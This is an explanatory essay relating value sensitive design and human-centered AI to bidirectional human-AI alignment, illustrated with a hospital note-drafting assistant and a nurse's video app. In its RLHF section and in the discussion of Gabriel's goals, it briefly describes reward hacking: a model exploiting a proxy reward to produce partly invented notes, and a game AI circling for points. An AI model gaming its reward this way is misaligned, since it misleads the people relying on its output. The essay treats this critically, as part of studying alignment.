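# Value sensitive design and human-centered AI as sources for bidirectional human-AI alignment

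## Three research traditions and the two directions of alignment

Since 2024, researchers in human-computer interaction and machine learning have put forward a framework called bidirectional human-AI alignment. They argue that developers should fit AI systems to human values, and that people and institutions should also learn to understand, criticise and adapt to those systems. Work on the first of these, the AI-to-human direction, is much older than the framework. Machine-learning researchers have pursued it as "alignment" since the 2010s. Designers began in the 1990s with value sensitive design (VSD), a method for building human values into ordinary software. Since about 2019, advocates of human-centered AI (HCAI), a looser movement, have pressed developers to judge AI by how well it serves people and stays under their control.

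### What alignment researchers ask

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend or as human values require. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that anyone who hands a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace the problem back to that remark and split it into two tasks. Outer alignment is specifying the purpose, and inner alignment is making sure that the system has adopted this purpose and not merely something close to it.

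Suppose a hospital buys an assistant to draft patient notes. The assistant summarizes a recording of each consultation, and the doctor corrects and signs the summary. Specifying a good note is already hard. The doctor wants it short, while the billing office wants every procedure listed. The patient would rather keep a remark about drinking out of the record, but the night nurse needs to know about it. Even if the hospital settles these conflicts, the assistant may have learned to produce text that looks like a good note rather than to write a good one.

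Definitions of alignment differ on whose purpose counts. Shen and her co-authors quote one by Michael Terry and colleagues, who describe the problem as getting an AI to produce the outcomes its creator or user intends, without undesirable side effects on individuals, groups or society. The patient in the example is neither creator nor user, so this definition includes the patient only as someone the side effects might hurt. Shen and her co-authors go further and take human values as the goal, including the values of people whom AI affects indirectly.

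### Training on human feedback

The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing. It can then produce a plausible patient note or a plausible forgery of one equally well, because nothing in this initial training favours useful or honest output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to add that preference.

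It starts with preference data. A person, often a contractor, sees two outputs the model produced for the same request and marks the better one. For the hospital, the outputs would be two drafts of a note on the same consultation. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.

They then use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a single score to an output for a given request. Training adjusts it until the outputs people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so the reward model is used in its place and can score large numbers of outputs that no person has seen.

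In the last step, the language model produces new drafts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards drafts that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original model. Without it, the language model can learn to produce strange text that scores highly for unintended reasons.

Human values enter this procedure mainly through the comparisons, and each comparison carries very little information. One rater may prefer the first draft because it mentions an allergy and another because its layout is tidier, but their choices look the same in the data. Neither rater attended the consultation, so neither can tell that the draft reports a heart examination the doctor never carried out. Shen and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they use a substitute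 that is easy to specify, such as the approval of human overseers, and the system then finds loopholes in the substitute. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. On the ward, it could produce a fluent, complete note that is partly invented.

Developers have since added other techniques to RLHF, including written statements of how a model should act. But the basic arrangement, in which people judge outputs and training turns their judgements into a score, is the relevant one to compare with design methods.

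General-purpose models and agents are both hard to fit into any method that starts from a known use. A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks its developer did not individually plan for. The model inside the note-drafting assistant may well be the same one that helps a teenager with homework and a lawyer with a contract, and the people who compared its outputs may never have thought about hospitals. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools towards a goal, with little human direction at each step. If the hospital also lets the assistant order the follow-up blood test and send the referral letter, the assistant becomes an agent, and a doctor who signs the draft is no longer approving everything the system does.

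### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman, now a professor at the University of Washington, began value sensitive design in the 1990s, doing much of the work with the psychologist Peter Kahn. They published an article on human agency and responsible computing in 1992, and Friedman presented the approach under its own name in the magazine *interactions* in 1996. Software teams then mostly cared whether a system worked, ran efficiently and was easy to use. Ethical questions tended to come up late, once a product was already causing trouble. Friedman wanted designers to treat values such as privacy and autonomy as part of the design problem from the start, and to work on them through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. She also wanted them to consider people who are affected by a system but never use it. A usability test of the note-drafting assistant would focus on the doctor,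 while a VSD team would also consider the patient, whose insurance claim may depend on what the software produces.

### Human-centered AI

HCAI has no single founder. Stanford University opened an institute under that name in 2019. Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist who had spent decades on user interface design, gave the movement its most developed design programme in papers from 2020 onwards and a 2022 book. He objected to measuring progress in AI by how closely a machine matches or beats a person, and to assuming that more automation must mean less human control. In his framework, designers aim for high levels of both automation and human control. For the hospital, this means judging the assistant more by whether the doctor keeps better records with it, and can still see and overrule what it does, than by whether its draft could pass for the doctor's own work.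 HCAI is broader and looser than VSD, and includes policy makers and university administrators as well as designers.

### The two directions

Drawing on a review of about 400 papers, Shen and colleagues defined bidirectional alignment in 2024 as two connected processes. The AI-to-human direction, which they call "Aligning AI to Humans", integrates what people specify into the training, steering and customising of AI. Its first research question is which values matter and how people can specify them, and its second is how developers can then build those values in. The human-to-AI direction, "Aligning Humans to AI", covers how people's thinking and behaviour adapt to AI. Its two questions are how people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI, and how individuals and societies change what they do in response to it.

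The definition of the second direction is milder than its name, which unfortunately sounds as if people were to be made to conform. The definition includes "critiquing" AI as well as collaborating with it and adapting to it. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) keep the name in *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They call this direction underexplored and write of "cognitive, behavioral, and societal adaptation".

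In the hospital, work in the AI-to-human direction changes the assistant. The developer might ask doctors, nurses and patients what a note is for, then train the model to mark low-confidence statements or leave out remarks that have no bearing on treatment. It might also let each department set its own format. In the human-to-AI direction, the hospital could teach doctors which errors the drafts tend to contain, have someone audit a sample of notes against the recordings every month, and decide who is responsible for a mistake in a note that a doctor signed without reading, all without changing the software.

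There is some evidence that the second kind of work is needed. Shen and her co-authors cite an earlier experiment by Shen and Ting-Hao Huang, in which explanations that AI developers considered effective did not help people spot a system's errors. They also cite a study by Zhuoyan Li and colleagues, who found that AI assistance changed how people saw their own writing and how they wrote. Neither study was about medical notes, but a doctor who used to work out a diagnosis while writing it up may well lose something when an AI writes the note, and improving the AI's draft would not restore it.

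The two directions are less distinct than their names suggest. A feature that links every sentence of the draft to the matching moment in the recording changes the software, but Shen and colleagues place explanations of this kind under the human-to-AI direction because they are meant to help people understand. The direction of a change therefore depends on its purpose rather than on what is changed.

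Value elicitation, meaning any procedure for finding out what people value, is harder to assign to one direction. The 2024 framework places it in the AI-to-human direction, as part of the first research question. But the same paper later lists the design of interfaces that draw out people's values as future research on the human-to-AI side. The first placement is more sensible, since the purpose of eliciting values is to fit the AI to them. The placement matters here because finding out what people value is also a large part of what VSD practitioners do.

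### Influence and resemblance

The overlap with VSD and HCAI raises three questions. Which parts of the AI-to-human direction come from design research? What do design methods add to machine learning methods, such as preference data and reward models? And where do design methods stop working, given that designers developed them for products with a known purpose and known users?

*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal for a workshop at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. It lists alignment workshops at machine-learning conferences in 2024 and says that the voice of human-computer interaction has been "notably absent". This is an interested judgement, since the proposal was promoting a workshop. It is also about who attends conferences, and machine-learning researchers may have taken up ideas from human-computer interaction without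 its researchers being there.

The first part of the question requires separating influence from resemblance. Influence leaves evidence, such as a citation of design research, a design researcher as co-author, or a borrowed method whose origin is named. A borrowed method is the strongest evidence because it shapes what researchers do, whereas a citation may show only that they know a work exists. Shared authorship falls somewhere in between, because people bring habits of work with them but do not always apply them. Resemblance means that two groups do similar things without any such evidence. It is often to be expected, since anyone trying to build a system for people who disagree will eventually need a way to handle the disagreement.

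The bidirectional papers include one example of resemblance and one of documented influence. In the 2024 framework, "humans" includes people who do not interact with AI but may be affected by it, which is very close to Friedman's notion of an indirect stakeholder. Yet the paper cites no work with Friedman or Shneiderman as first author, so on that evidence the likeness is a resemblance. Friedman's ideas may still have influenced the framework, since several of its authors come from human-computer interaction, where those ideas have circulated for decades, but that is a guess. The workshop proposal shows documented, though thin, influence. Shen and colleagues list value-sensitive design (VSD) among the keywords for their theme on alignment objectives and cite Friedman's 1996 article, but they include no VSD procedure for participants to carry out.

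The distinction matters in practice for the hospital. If its developer had adopted VSD's interview methods, thirty years of experience with those interviews, including how they go wrong, would apply fairly directly to the assistant. If the developer had instead arrived at something similar by collecting ratings from contractors, that experience would be suggestive at best. Somebody would have to check whether asking a patient why a note bothers her produces the same kind of knowledge as asking a stranger which of two notes is better.

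## The three investigations of value sensitive design

In a VSD project, asking a patient why a note bothers her would be part of an empirical investigation. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning combine this with conceptual and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, the team considers who is affected and what the values at stake mean. In a technical investigation, it studies or builds the technology. The team is supposed to move back and forth among all three, so that a finding in one can overturn a decision made in another.

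### The interactional position

VSD combines these kinds of work because it holds that people shape the tools they build, which then shape how people live. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) call this an interactional stance in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*. They reject both technological determinism, the view that a technology changes society in its own way whatever people want from it, and social determinism, the view that people and institutions do all the shaping.

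In their earlier paper, Friedman and colleagues describe this in terms of "value suitabilities". A technology's properties make some values easier to support and others harder, but they do not determine the outcome. Their example is a video link between offices. Some systems blur the picture, which favours the privacy of the person on camera. Others show it clearly, which helps colleagues see who is around and what they are doing. But colleagues with a clear picture could still agree to switch the camera off at lunch, and blurring does little to protect the privacy of an employee whose manager only wants to know when she arrived.

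On the interactional view, technology neither fixes values nor is neutral, so a team has to inspect the design and study the users. It also needs to define a value such as privacy before it can say whether either the design or the users' behaviour protects it.

### What each investigation produces

A conceptual investigation starts with questions that a team can begin to answer at a desk. Whom does the design affect, and how? Which values are involved, and how should the team trade them off? Should a moral value such as privacy outweigh a preference about appearance? The investigation produces a list of the people affected, with the likely benefits and harms to each, and a working definition of each important value. In VSD, a value is roughly anything people consider important in life.

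The definition a team chooses affects what it tests. In a study of trust online, Friedman, Kahn and Daniel Howe proposed that people trust when they believe that others who could harm them will not. A US expert board had used "trust" for systems that perform as expected, for instance by being reliable and secure. The hospital in the running example would earn trust in its note-drafting assistant by reducing errors under the board's definition, but under Friedman's it would also have to consider whether patients believe the hospital will keep their notes from people who might use the notes against them.

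In an empirical investigation, researchers find out how people understand these values in practice, which ones they put first when values conflict, and whether they act as they say they do. Researchers can use any method from the social sciences, including interviews, surveys, experiments and measurements of heart rate. They may also study organizations, since a company's incentives affect which values its designers have time to consider. They do some of this work before the design, to inform it, and some afterwards, to check whether the design succeeded.

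Technical investigations take two forms. In retrospective analysis, the team examines how the properties of an existing technology help or hinder a value. In proactive design, it builds something to support the values it has identified. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a notification service that Fuchs built for office groups, in which one person's wish for privacy automatically overrides the others' wish to know what that person is doing.

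Retrospective analysis and empirical research can look alike because both involve observation, but they differ in what the team observes. Reading through a browser's default settings is technical work, while watching people try to change them is empirical work.

### The watcher and the watched

In the best-known VSD case, Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues wanted to know whether a live picture of the outdoors could give people in windowless offices some of the benefits of a real view. *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) describes the installation. The team mounted a high-definition camera on the roof of a university building, pointing at a plaza with a fountain. In an office about 15 feet below, they covered the window with a 50-inch plasma screen that showed almost the same view as the window.

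The team ran a conventional user study of people in the office, comparing the screen, the real window and a curtained-off window on measures such as recovery from mild stress. In their conceptual investigation, they also asked who else the screen affected, most obviously the people crossing the plaza. Friedman and colleagues admit that almost anyone, including future generations, could count as an indirect stakeholder of almost anything, so they concentrated on the group the camera most clearly affected. They also had to consider what privacy could mean in a place where anybody can see you.

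On the technical side, people in the plaza can see who is looking down at them from a window, but not who is watching them on a screen. Video can also be recorded, or sent to any number of screens anywhere in the world. In the empirical work, researchers asked people about these possibilities.

The researchers first surveyed 750 people in the plaza, more than half of them aged 18 to 25. In the questionnaire, they explained that a screen in a nearby office was showing the scene live and that faces were recognizable. They asked about people's feelings before mentioning privacy. Later they listed seven places where the picture might appear, from an office in the same building to millions of homes around the world, and asked whether each was "all right". In a third of the questionnaires they said that the video was being recorded, in another third they said that it was not, and in the rest they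 did not say.

Only 22% thought the display violated their privacy. Of those 165 people, 72% wanted a law against such displays, but just 36% thought it would still violate their privacy if a large sign announced the camera. Women were more likely than men to think the display violated privacy (27% versus 17%) and more likely to object to each of the seven settings.

The researchers had expected objections to grow with the size of the audience, but for most people neither the location nor the number of viewers made a difference. Among the 294 who distinguished between settings, 80% objected to being watched from a single apartment half a mile away, but only 66% objected to being watched from thousands of homes in the same city. The interviews suggested that people thought someone in a large audience might come to help in an emergency, whereas one person watching from a nearby apartment might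 be a stalker.

The researchers interviewed another 120 people for about 20 minutes each, in four groups of 30 with equal numbers of men and women. One group was in the plaza. Another sat in the office in front of the working screen. The other two sat in the same office and had to imagine the screen, one group facing the real window and the other facing a closed curtain.

Of the 15 men in front of the working screen, no more than one objected to any of the seven settings. Among the 15 men in the plaza, between 13% and 40% objected, depending on the setting. The women's answers did not differ significantly between the two positions. Men who only imagined the screen answered much like the men in the plaza, so men's concern fell only when they were actually enjoying the view. A team relying on hypothetical questions would have missed this. Friedman and colleagues suggest that women feel more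 exposed to dangers such as stalking and remain concerned about them in whatever role they are in. This explanation is plausible, but groups of 15 are small, and the study did not test it directly.

In the interviews, people also gave reasons for their verdicts. The team used half of the transcripts, which came to about 1,160 pages in total, to build a coding manual that defines each type of reason and gives examples, and then applied it to all the interviews. A second trained coder recoded 24 interviews, and the two coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for reasons and 0.92 for verdicts (kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect). When people found a setting "not all right", they appealed to informed consent in 38% of cases on average and to privacy in 29%. Many also compared the screen with what a window or a pair of eyes can do. The numbers in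 each group were too small for statistical tests on these reasons, but the results suggest that a team asking only about privacy would have misunderstood part of the objection.

In the University of Washington press release *When it comes to privacy gender matters* (2006), Kahn said that 55% of those surveyed had some concern about a camera collecting their image in public and a screen showing it elsewhere. That 55% includes everyone who objected to at least one of the survey's seven settings, most of which did not exist. The other 45% accepted all seven. For the actual screen, 22% is the better figure. But between 53% and 93% of interviewees objected to recording, depending on their sex and group.

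The researchers also acknowledge that their questions directed people towards privacy and away from benefits such as security, so the results may be an upper limit on concern. Most participants were young people on one American campus, though the University of Washington reports that a follow-up at the University of Stockholm found a similar pattern.

The results suggest fairly simple design decisions, such as never recording the picture, keeping it inside the building and putting up a sign. But the 2006 paper ends with people's judgements and does not report a redesigned display. Its main practical advice is to include women on the design team and among the users and bystanders the team consults.

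### Cookies and informed consent

An earlier project on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows more clearly how findings feed back into software. Friedman worked on it with Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and others. Their conceptual investigation drew on research ethics, including the Belmont Report, a US statement of principles for protecting people who take part in experiments, and produced five criteria for informed consent online. A site must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them. The user must also be competent to decide, act voluntarily and have a clear opportunity to accept or refuse, including by withdrawing later.

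The team then used these criteria to analyze how the leading browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, had developed between 1995 and 1999. Both had improved by giving users more information about cookies and more ways to refuse them. But the browsers still did not explain what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and Internet Explorer users had to refuse third-party cookies one by one. As in 1995, both browsers accepted every cookie by default without telling the user.

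Next the team redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. They added a sidebar that showed a coloured entry whenever a site set a cookie, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Users could click an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it on the spot, or ignore it and keep reading.

The team tested this on users while building it and found that their definition of consent was incomplete. People who face constant requests about trivial matters stop paying attention before an important one arrives. If the requests become annoying enough, they accept or refuse everything automatically. A browser could therefore meet all five criteria and still fail to obtain meaningful consent, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to the definition.

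This case best illustrates how the investigations are meant to work together. Friedman and colleagues used their definition of consent to find faults in existing browsers and guide a new design, then corrected the definition after testing that design. The work had a more modest effect on what people used. They report that the tools were deployed as a Mozilla plug-in, which helps only people who choose to install it, although one of their main complaints had been about the default settings that novices get.

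### The toolkit and value scenarios

The three investigations set out what a team needs to find out, but give little guidance on its day-to-day work. Friedman and others therefore developed more specific methods over two decades, and the 2017 survey collects fourteen of them.

| Purpose | Methods | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the people affected | Direct and indirect stakeholder analysis | Lists users and non-users, with benefits and harms to each |
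| Keep track of whose values are whose | Value source analysis | Separates the project's stated values from those of designers and stakeholders |
| Widen the range of solutions | Co-evolution of technology and social structure | Designs policies or rules together with the software |
| Represent values or draw them out | Value scenario; value sketch; semi-structured interview; scalable information dimensions; mock-up, prototype or field deployment; action-reflection model | Uses stories, drawings, questions or models to get people to think about what matters to them |
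| Study values over time | Ethnographically informed inquiry | Follows a community as it adapts to a technology |
| Analyse answers and options | Coding manual; value dams and flows | Sorts reasons into categories; drops options that some people strongly oppose |
| Apply a worked-out definition | Model for informed consent online | Checks a system against the criteria from the cookie project |
| Prompt discussion | Envisioning Cards | Works through exercises from a set of 32 cards |

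The plaza project alone used five of these methods: stakeholder analysis, interviews, a coding manual, a field deployment and scalable information dimensions. With scalable information dimensions, researchers vary something like distance or audience size from one question to the next, as the plaza researchers did with their seven settings.

Value scenarios are short stories about a technology in use. Designers had long written scenarios to work out how one person would use a particular feature. A value scenario can also include people who never use the product, the values at stake, and what happens when very many people use the product for years. It can follow indirect effects and changes to the wider system around the product.

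Friedman and colleagues reprint a story by Czeskis and others, who wrote about 20 such stories while studying phones that let parents monitor teenagers. In it, Paul, a widower, trusts his 14-year-old son Ben. A colleague who secretly reads her daughter's messages with an app called PhoneTracker tells Paul that parents who don't do the same are negligent. He resists at first, then installs the app on Ben's phone. He finds nothing wrong, but he learns a good deal about Ben's friend Jon that Jon's own parents probably don't know. Ben then catches him looking at the PhoneTracker website, throws the phone away and stops talking to him, and their relationship never fully recovers.

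The app works perfectly throughout, so an ordinary usability test would find nothing to fix. It would miss the harm that comes from Jon never having agreed to any of this, and from people beginning to see trust as neglect once enough parents use the app.

A scenario for the hospital might be set five years from now, when every clinic records its consultations. Patients have learned that whatever they say ends up in a searchable file, so some no longer mention their drinking. Each note accurately records what the patient said, but doctors know less about their patients than before. A team comparing the quality of individual drafts would be unlikely to think of this problem.

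A story is not evidence that anything in it will happen, and designers can only write about dangers they can imagine. One remedy is to let other people write the stories. Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, and the service providers and police officers who deal with them, for stories about how a phone could keep a homeless young person safe. One young man wanted to record police officers who harassed him. A young woman wrote that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking made dangerous drivers less likely to stop, which works even if the phone is broken. Another young man doubted that phones helped, because anyone who called the police might get beaten up later for snitching.

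In a later project, Yoo and colleagues put some of these stories back into the design process. People from the same groups made models of a phone, chose one of 11 story cards, and then either changed the model to suit the story or explained why it needed no change. Designers have thus written value scenarios for conceptual work, researchers have collected them for empirical work, and people have used them to revise a model in technical work.

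### How well the method has been tested

Friedman and colleagues called the cookie project a proof of concept. Much of the early evidence for VSD is also proof of concept, showing that a team can define a value precisely, find where existing software falls short of it and build software that comes closer. This was worth showing because many people doubted that engineers could work with values at all.

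Showing that VSD leads to better products than other methods is much harder. Researchers would have to give the same brief to a VSD team and a team using ordinary usability methods, then ask the people affected which result they prefer. The plaza study included no such comparison, and the cookie team ran its tests to improve its own design along the way. VSD researchers have named evaluation as one of the main problems they still have to solve. They have also asked for a shared collection of failed projects, because design literature mostly records successes.

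Popularity is a poor substitute for such tests. Friedman and colleagues counted over 3,500 works containing the phrase "value sensitive design" on Google Scholar in October 2017, but a work can contain the phrase without using the method. Although they favored methods that several projects had used and refined, they list only one foundational study each for value source analysis, ethnographically informed inquiry and the action-reflection model. Friedman is first author of many of the studies behind the other methods. This is normal for a young approach, but it leaves open how well the approach works for people she did not train.

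Few projects appear to complete all three investigations, although the 2017 survey describes a robust VSD process as one that typically includes them all, repeated and combined. When Friedman and colleagues chose three case studies to explain the method, one was finished and two were still under way. *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) describes even *The Watcher and the Watched* as a conceptual and empirical study.

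Gammon and colleagues see an advantage in this for teachers, because students can learn from doing just one part. Most classrooms can't support the full set of investigations, since students can rarely survey real stakeholders or see a design in use. An incomplete process is more serious for a product that people depend on. Much of the recent work on values in healthcare AI only identifies what patients and doctors care about, most often trust, and only a few projects reach a prototype. If a hospital's team stopped there, it would know that patients worry about who reads their notes but would not have changed the software to address that concern.

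## What counts as a value in design and in machine learning

A VSD researcher who hears patients worry about who reads their notes would record "privacy" as a value. A machine-learning engineer would more likely record the patients' choice between two notes as a preference. A psychologist might give the patients a questionnaire and report how highly they rank security. All three could fairly claim to be studying human values, but they would give the developer of the note-drafting assistant different information.

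Some of these differences are hard to see in the example of patient privacy, because hardly anyone thinks patients are wrong to want it. Suppose instead that a nurse at the same hospital is in bed at half past eleven with an early shift the next day. She is watching short videos and tells the app's assistant to keep finding good ones so she doesn't get bored. Most nights she watches until two. On Sunday, she told the same assistant that she wanted to be asleep by eleven.

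### Friedman's definition and Schwartz's

Friedman's definition of a value has changed. In 1997 she concentrated on values that concern human welfare and justice, and set aside tastes such as drinking tea instead of soda. In 2006 Friedman and colleagues defined a value as what a person or group considers important in life, and morning tea was one of their examples. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) keep this broad definition but restore some of the earlier emphasis by adding that their focus is on ethics and morality.

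This focus draws on the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who distinguished moral, conventional and personal judgements. People justify moral judgements by appealing to fairness, rights or welfare. Conventional judgements concern customs that help social life run smoothly, and personal judgements concern matters left to the individual. Friedman considered all three because circumstances can give a personal choice moral weight. Most people in Western societies consider wearing a bathrobe a personal choice, but many would find it disrespectful, and so morally wrong, at a dignitary's funeral.

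Under this definition, the nurse's hour of videos, her sleep and the safety of tomorrow's patients all count as values. A VSD team would focus most on the patients' safety and the nurse's health, but the definition does not determine what the assistant should do.

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out a theory of values in 1992 to explain how people differ. He defined values as broad goals that people consider desirable and use as guiding principles across many situations. He distinguished ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, someone who pursues power will often find it hard to pursue universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

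Under Schwartz's theory, one night of scrolling reveals little about the nurse's values. A psychologist would want to know whether she also seeks pleasure and novelty in the rest of her life, and how she ranks them against benevolence or achievement. The theory would describe her priorities without judging them, so it would give no grounds for calling it a mistake if she put hedonism above everything else.

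### Gabriel's six goals

A description of someone's priorities is not enough for alignment researchers, who need to know what an AI should do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six goals that these researchers often treat as one. The nurse's request shows how much these goals can differ.

| Goal | What the AI does, on Gabriel's definition | What it might do for the nurse |
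|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Play videos until the battery runs out |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Find good videos, but stop when she falls asleep |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Play videos until two, even on nights when she doesn't ask |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Stop early, if she would then care more about sleep |
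| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Encourage her to sleep now |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Perhaps remind her of what she said on Sunday, then let her choose |

Few researchers want an AI that follows instructions literally. Gabriel recalls an AI that was supposed to win a boat race in a computer game but learned to circle forever, collecting points. An AI that understood people's intentions would avoid such mistakes, but even clear intentions can be harmful or misinformed.

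Gabriel has three objections to revealed preferences. People prefer things that harm them, because of addiction or because they care too little about the future. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these preferences are malicious. And they adapt to deprivation, so someone who has had very little may not want much. The nurse may scroll at midnight partly because she has stopped expecting free time during the day.

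Informed preferences would correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but they cannot be identified by observation alone. They could also be harmful, since a well-informed person who reasons well can still pursue a terrible end. Gabriel views interests more favorably, because people broadly agree that health, security and relationships are good for us. But stealing may be in a person's interest and still be wrong, and appealing to interests does not settle whose interests count.

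He therefore favours values, by which he means beliefs about what is good and what people ought to promote. These can include principles that combine the other goals. He gives the example of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Under this principle, nobody should interfere with the nurse for being tired unless she is too tired to measure out a patient's morphine.

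Shen and colleagues rely partly on Gabriel's analysis when they make human values the goal of bidirectional alignment, but Gabriel uses "values" in a slightly different sense from Friedman. Late-night videos may be important to the nurse, and so meet VSD's broad definition of a value, even if the assistant has no moral reason to supply them.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition as too vague to apply. It proposes instead that values are criteria people use in making choices, as long as those criteria are not just means to something else. A developer can ask people about these criteria. If the nurse explained that she stays up to have an hour in which nobody needs her, the assistant could help her find that hour at a better time, perhaps without videos.

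### Why preferences are not values

Clicks and viewing time are the obvious evidence of what a video app's users prefer. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), there is an emerging consensus that such evidence is not sufficient for alignment, since a person may click on something that neither benefits her nor reflects her values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller argument.

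1. A preference is only an ordering of two options. It can mean that someone tends to choose one, likes it more or judges it better overall, but it does not include her reasons.
2. Values are richer concepts. To call a meal healthy or a joke funny is to describe it as well as to approve of it.
3. People construct preferences from their values. They judge the options by each value that matters, weigh these judgements against one another as far as they can, and then decide.
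4. Preferences therefore contain less information than values. Two people can make the same choice for different reasons, and someone whose values conflict may have no preference at all.
5. To work out what a person would endorse in a new situation, an AI needs to know her reasons and how she weighs them.
6. So preferences can be evidence of what people value, but an AI should not treat satisfying them as its goal.

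Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with someone who must choose between a democracy where she may end up poor and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one should make her prefer it, but it may not. A reward model cannot represent this because it gives each option a single score, and any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

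Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that scoring each value separately and then adding up the scores is an improvement, but still not enough. Adding assumes a rate of exchange between values, which the emigrant lacks, and the total does not show why one value counted for more than another. An AI also cannot judge helpfulness from the action alone, because it has to work out what the person was trying to do and whether the action brought her closer to it.

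The third step looks doubtful for habits, since the nurse may swipe to the next video without weighing anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this, noting that people can store the results of earlier decisions as habits and act on them without repeating the stages. This exception supports the overall argument, because behaviour is an even worse guide to a person's values when it comes from a habit that no longer has much to do with them.

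The model of choice that machine-learning researchers most often use, called Boltzmann rationality, shows how the information gets lost. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two options, A and B, this gives:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

Here U is how much the person values an option, and β is how reliably she picks the one she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β increases she gets closer to always picking the option she values more. Suppose the nurse chooses another video over putting down her phone nine times out of ten. Then β multiplied by the difference in utility is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. The model has no separate term for compulsion, so if β is positive, this result implies that she values the video more.

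Inferring the nurse's values from her behaviour depends on assuming that β is positive. Only the product of β and U affects the probabilities, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. Her behaviour therefore fits equally well with someone who mostly gets what she values and someone who mostly acts against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out the second reading.

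### The reply that preferences are measurable

Gabriel objects to using revealed preferences, but he also gives the main reasons to use them. The data are available, economists have studied the approach for decades, and an AI can respond to behaviour as it happens. An app can count the nurse's swipes but cannot directly observe what she ought to care about. There is also a political reason, which I think deserves more weight than it usually gets.

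Allowing developers to overrule people's choices in the name of their "real" values gives developers considerable power over them. Following people's actual choices limits that power.

But the app measures behaviour, and inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions like the one about β. Gabriel adds that behaviour is informative only about choices people face, so it is a poor guide to emergencies, where an AI's decisions may matter most.

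Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of the reply. They don't object to a single score for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They also note that raters in RLHF usually judge which output is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they personally like. In their view, RLHF already uses preferences as data for learning standards such as helpfulness, even though developers describe it as alignment with human preferences. The fact that preferences can be measured is therefore a good reason to collect data on them, but not to make them the goal.

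Researchers can also try to measure values, though the results are less reliable. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several language models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed each of Schwartz's values, on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign of the rating differed between models for 48% of items. Ranking texts against each other reduced this to 29% and raised agreement with human labels on which of two texts ranked higher from 77.4% to 84.2%. The texts were mostly ranked in pairs, and for pairs the paper's formula is the one above with β set to 1. This attempt to get beyond preferences therefore still relied mostly on pairwise comparison, but with a more specific question, such as which text expresses more benevolence instead of which is better.

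Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI instead with the standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate. They suggest that a good assistant admits that it is unsure what someone wants, respects that person's autonomy without manipulating them, and considers other people. This is reasonable guidance for the nurse's app, but it leaves open who defines a good assistant. Gabriel reaches a similar point when he asks for a fair way to choose principles among people who reasonably disagree. By then, VSD researchers had been arguing for a decade about who may decide which values count.

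### The dispute over VSD's list

In 2003, Friedman and Kahn discussed twelve values "with ethical import". Nine of them were privacy, property, autonomy, trust, accountability, informed consent, human welfare, freedom from bias and making technology usable by everyone. Friedman and Kahn traced these nine to the moral traditions of deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. The other three were calmness, identity and environmental sustainability. They warned that the values overlapped and the list was incomplete. The 2006 version added courtesy.

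The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that VSD lacked a supporting ethical theory. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, summarize her objection as a lack of grounds for declaring values normative when technologies are complex and societies keep changing. The problem follows from defining values as what people find important. What people find important is a fact about them, and Friedman and colleagues themselves accept that facts alone do not establish what anyone ought to do. Without a further principle, a team cannot explain why it should support the nurse's wish for rest but not a manager's wish to spy on her.

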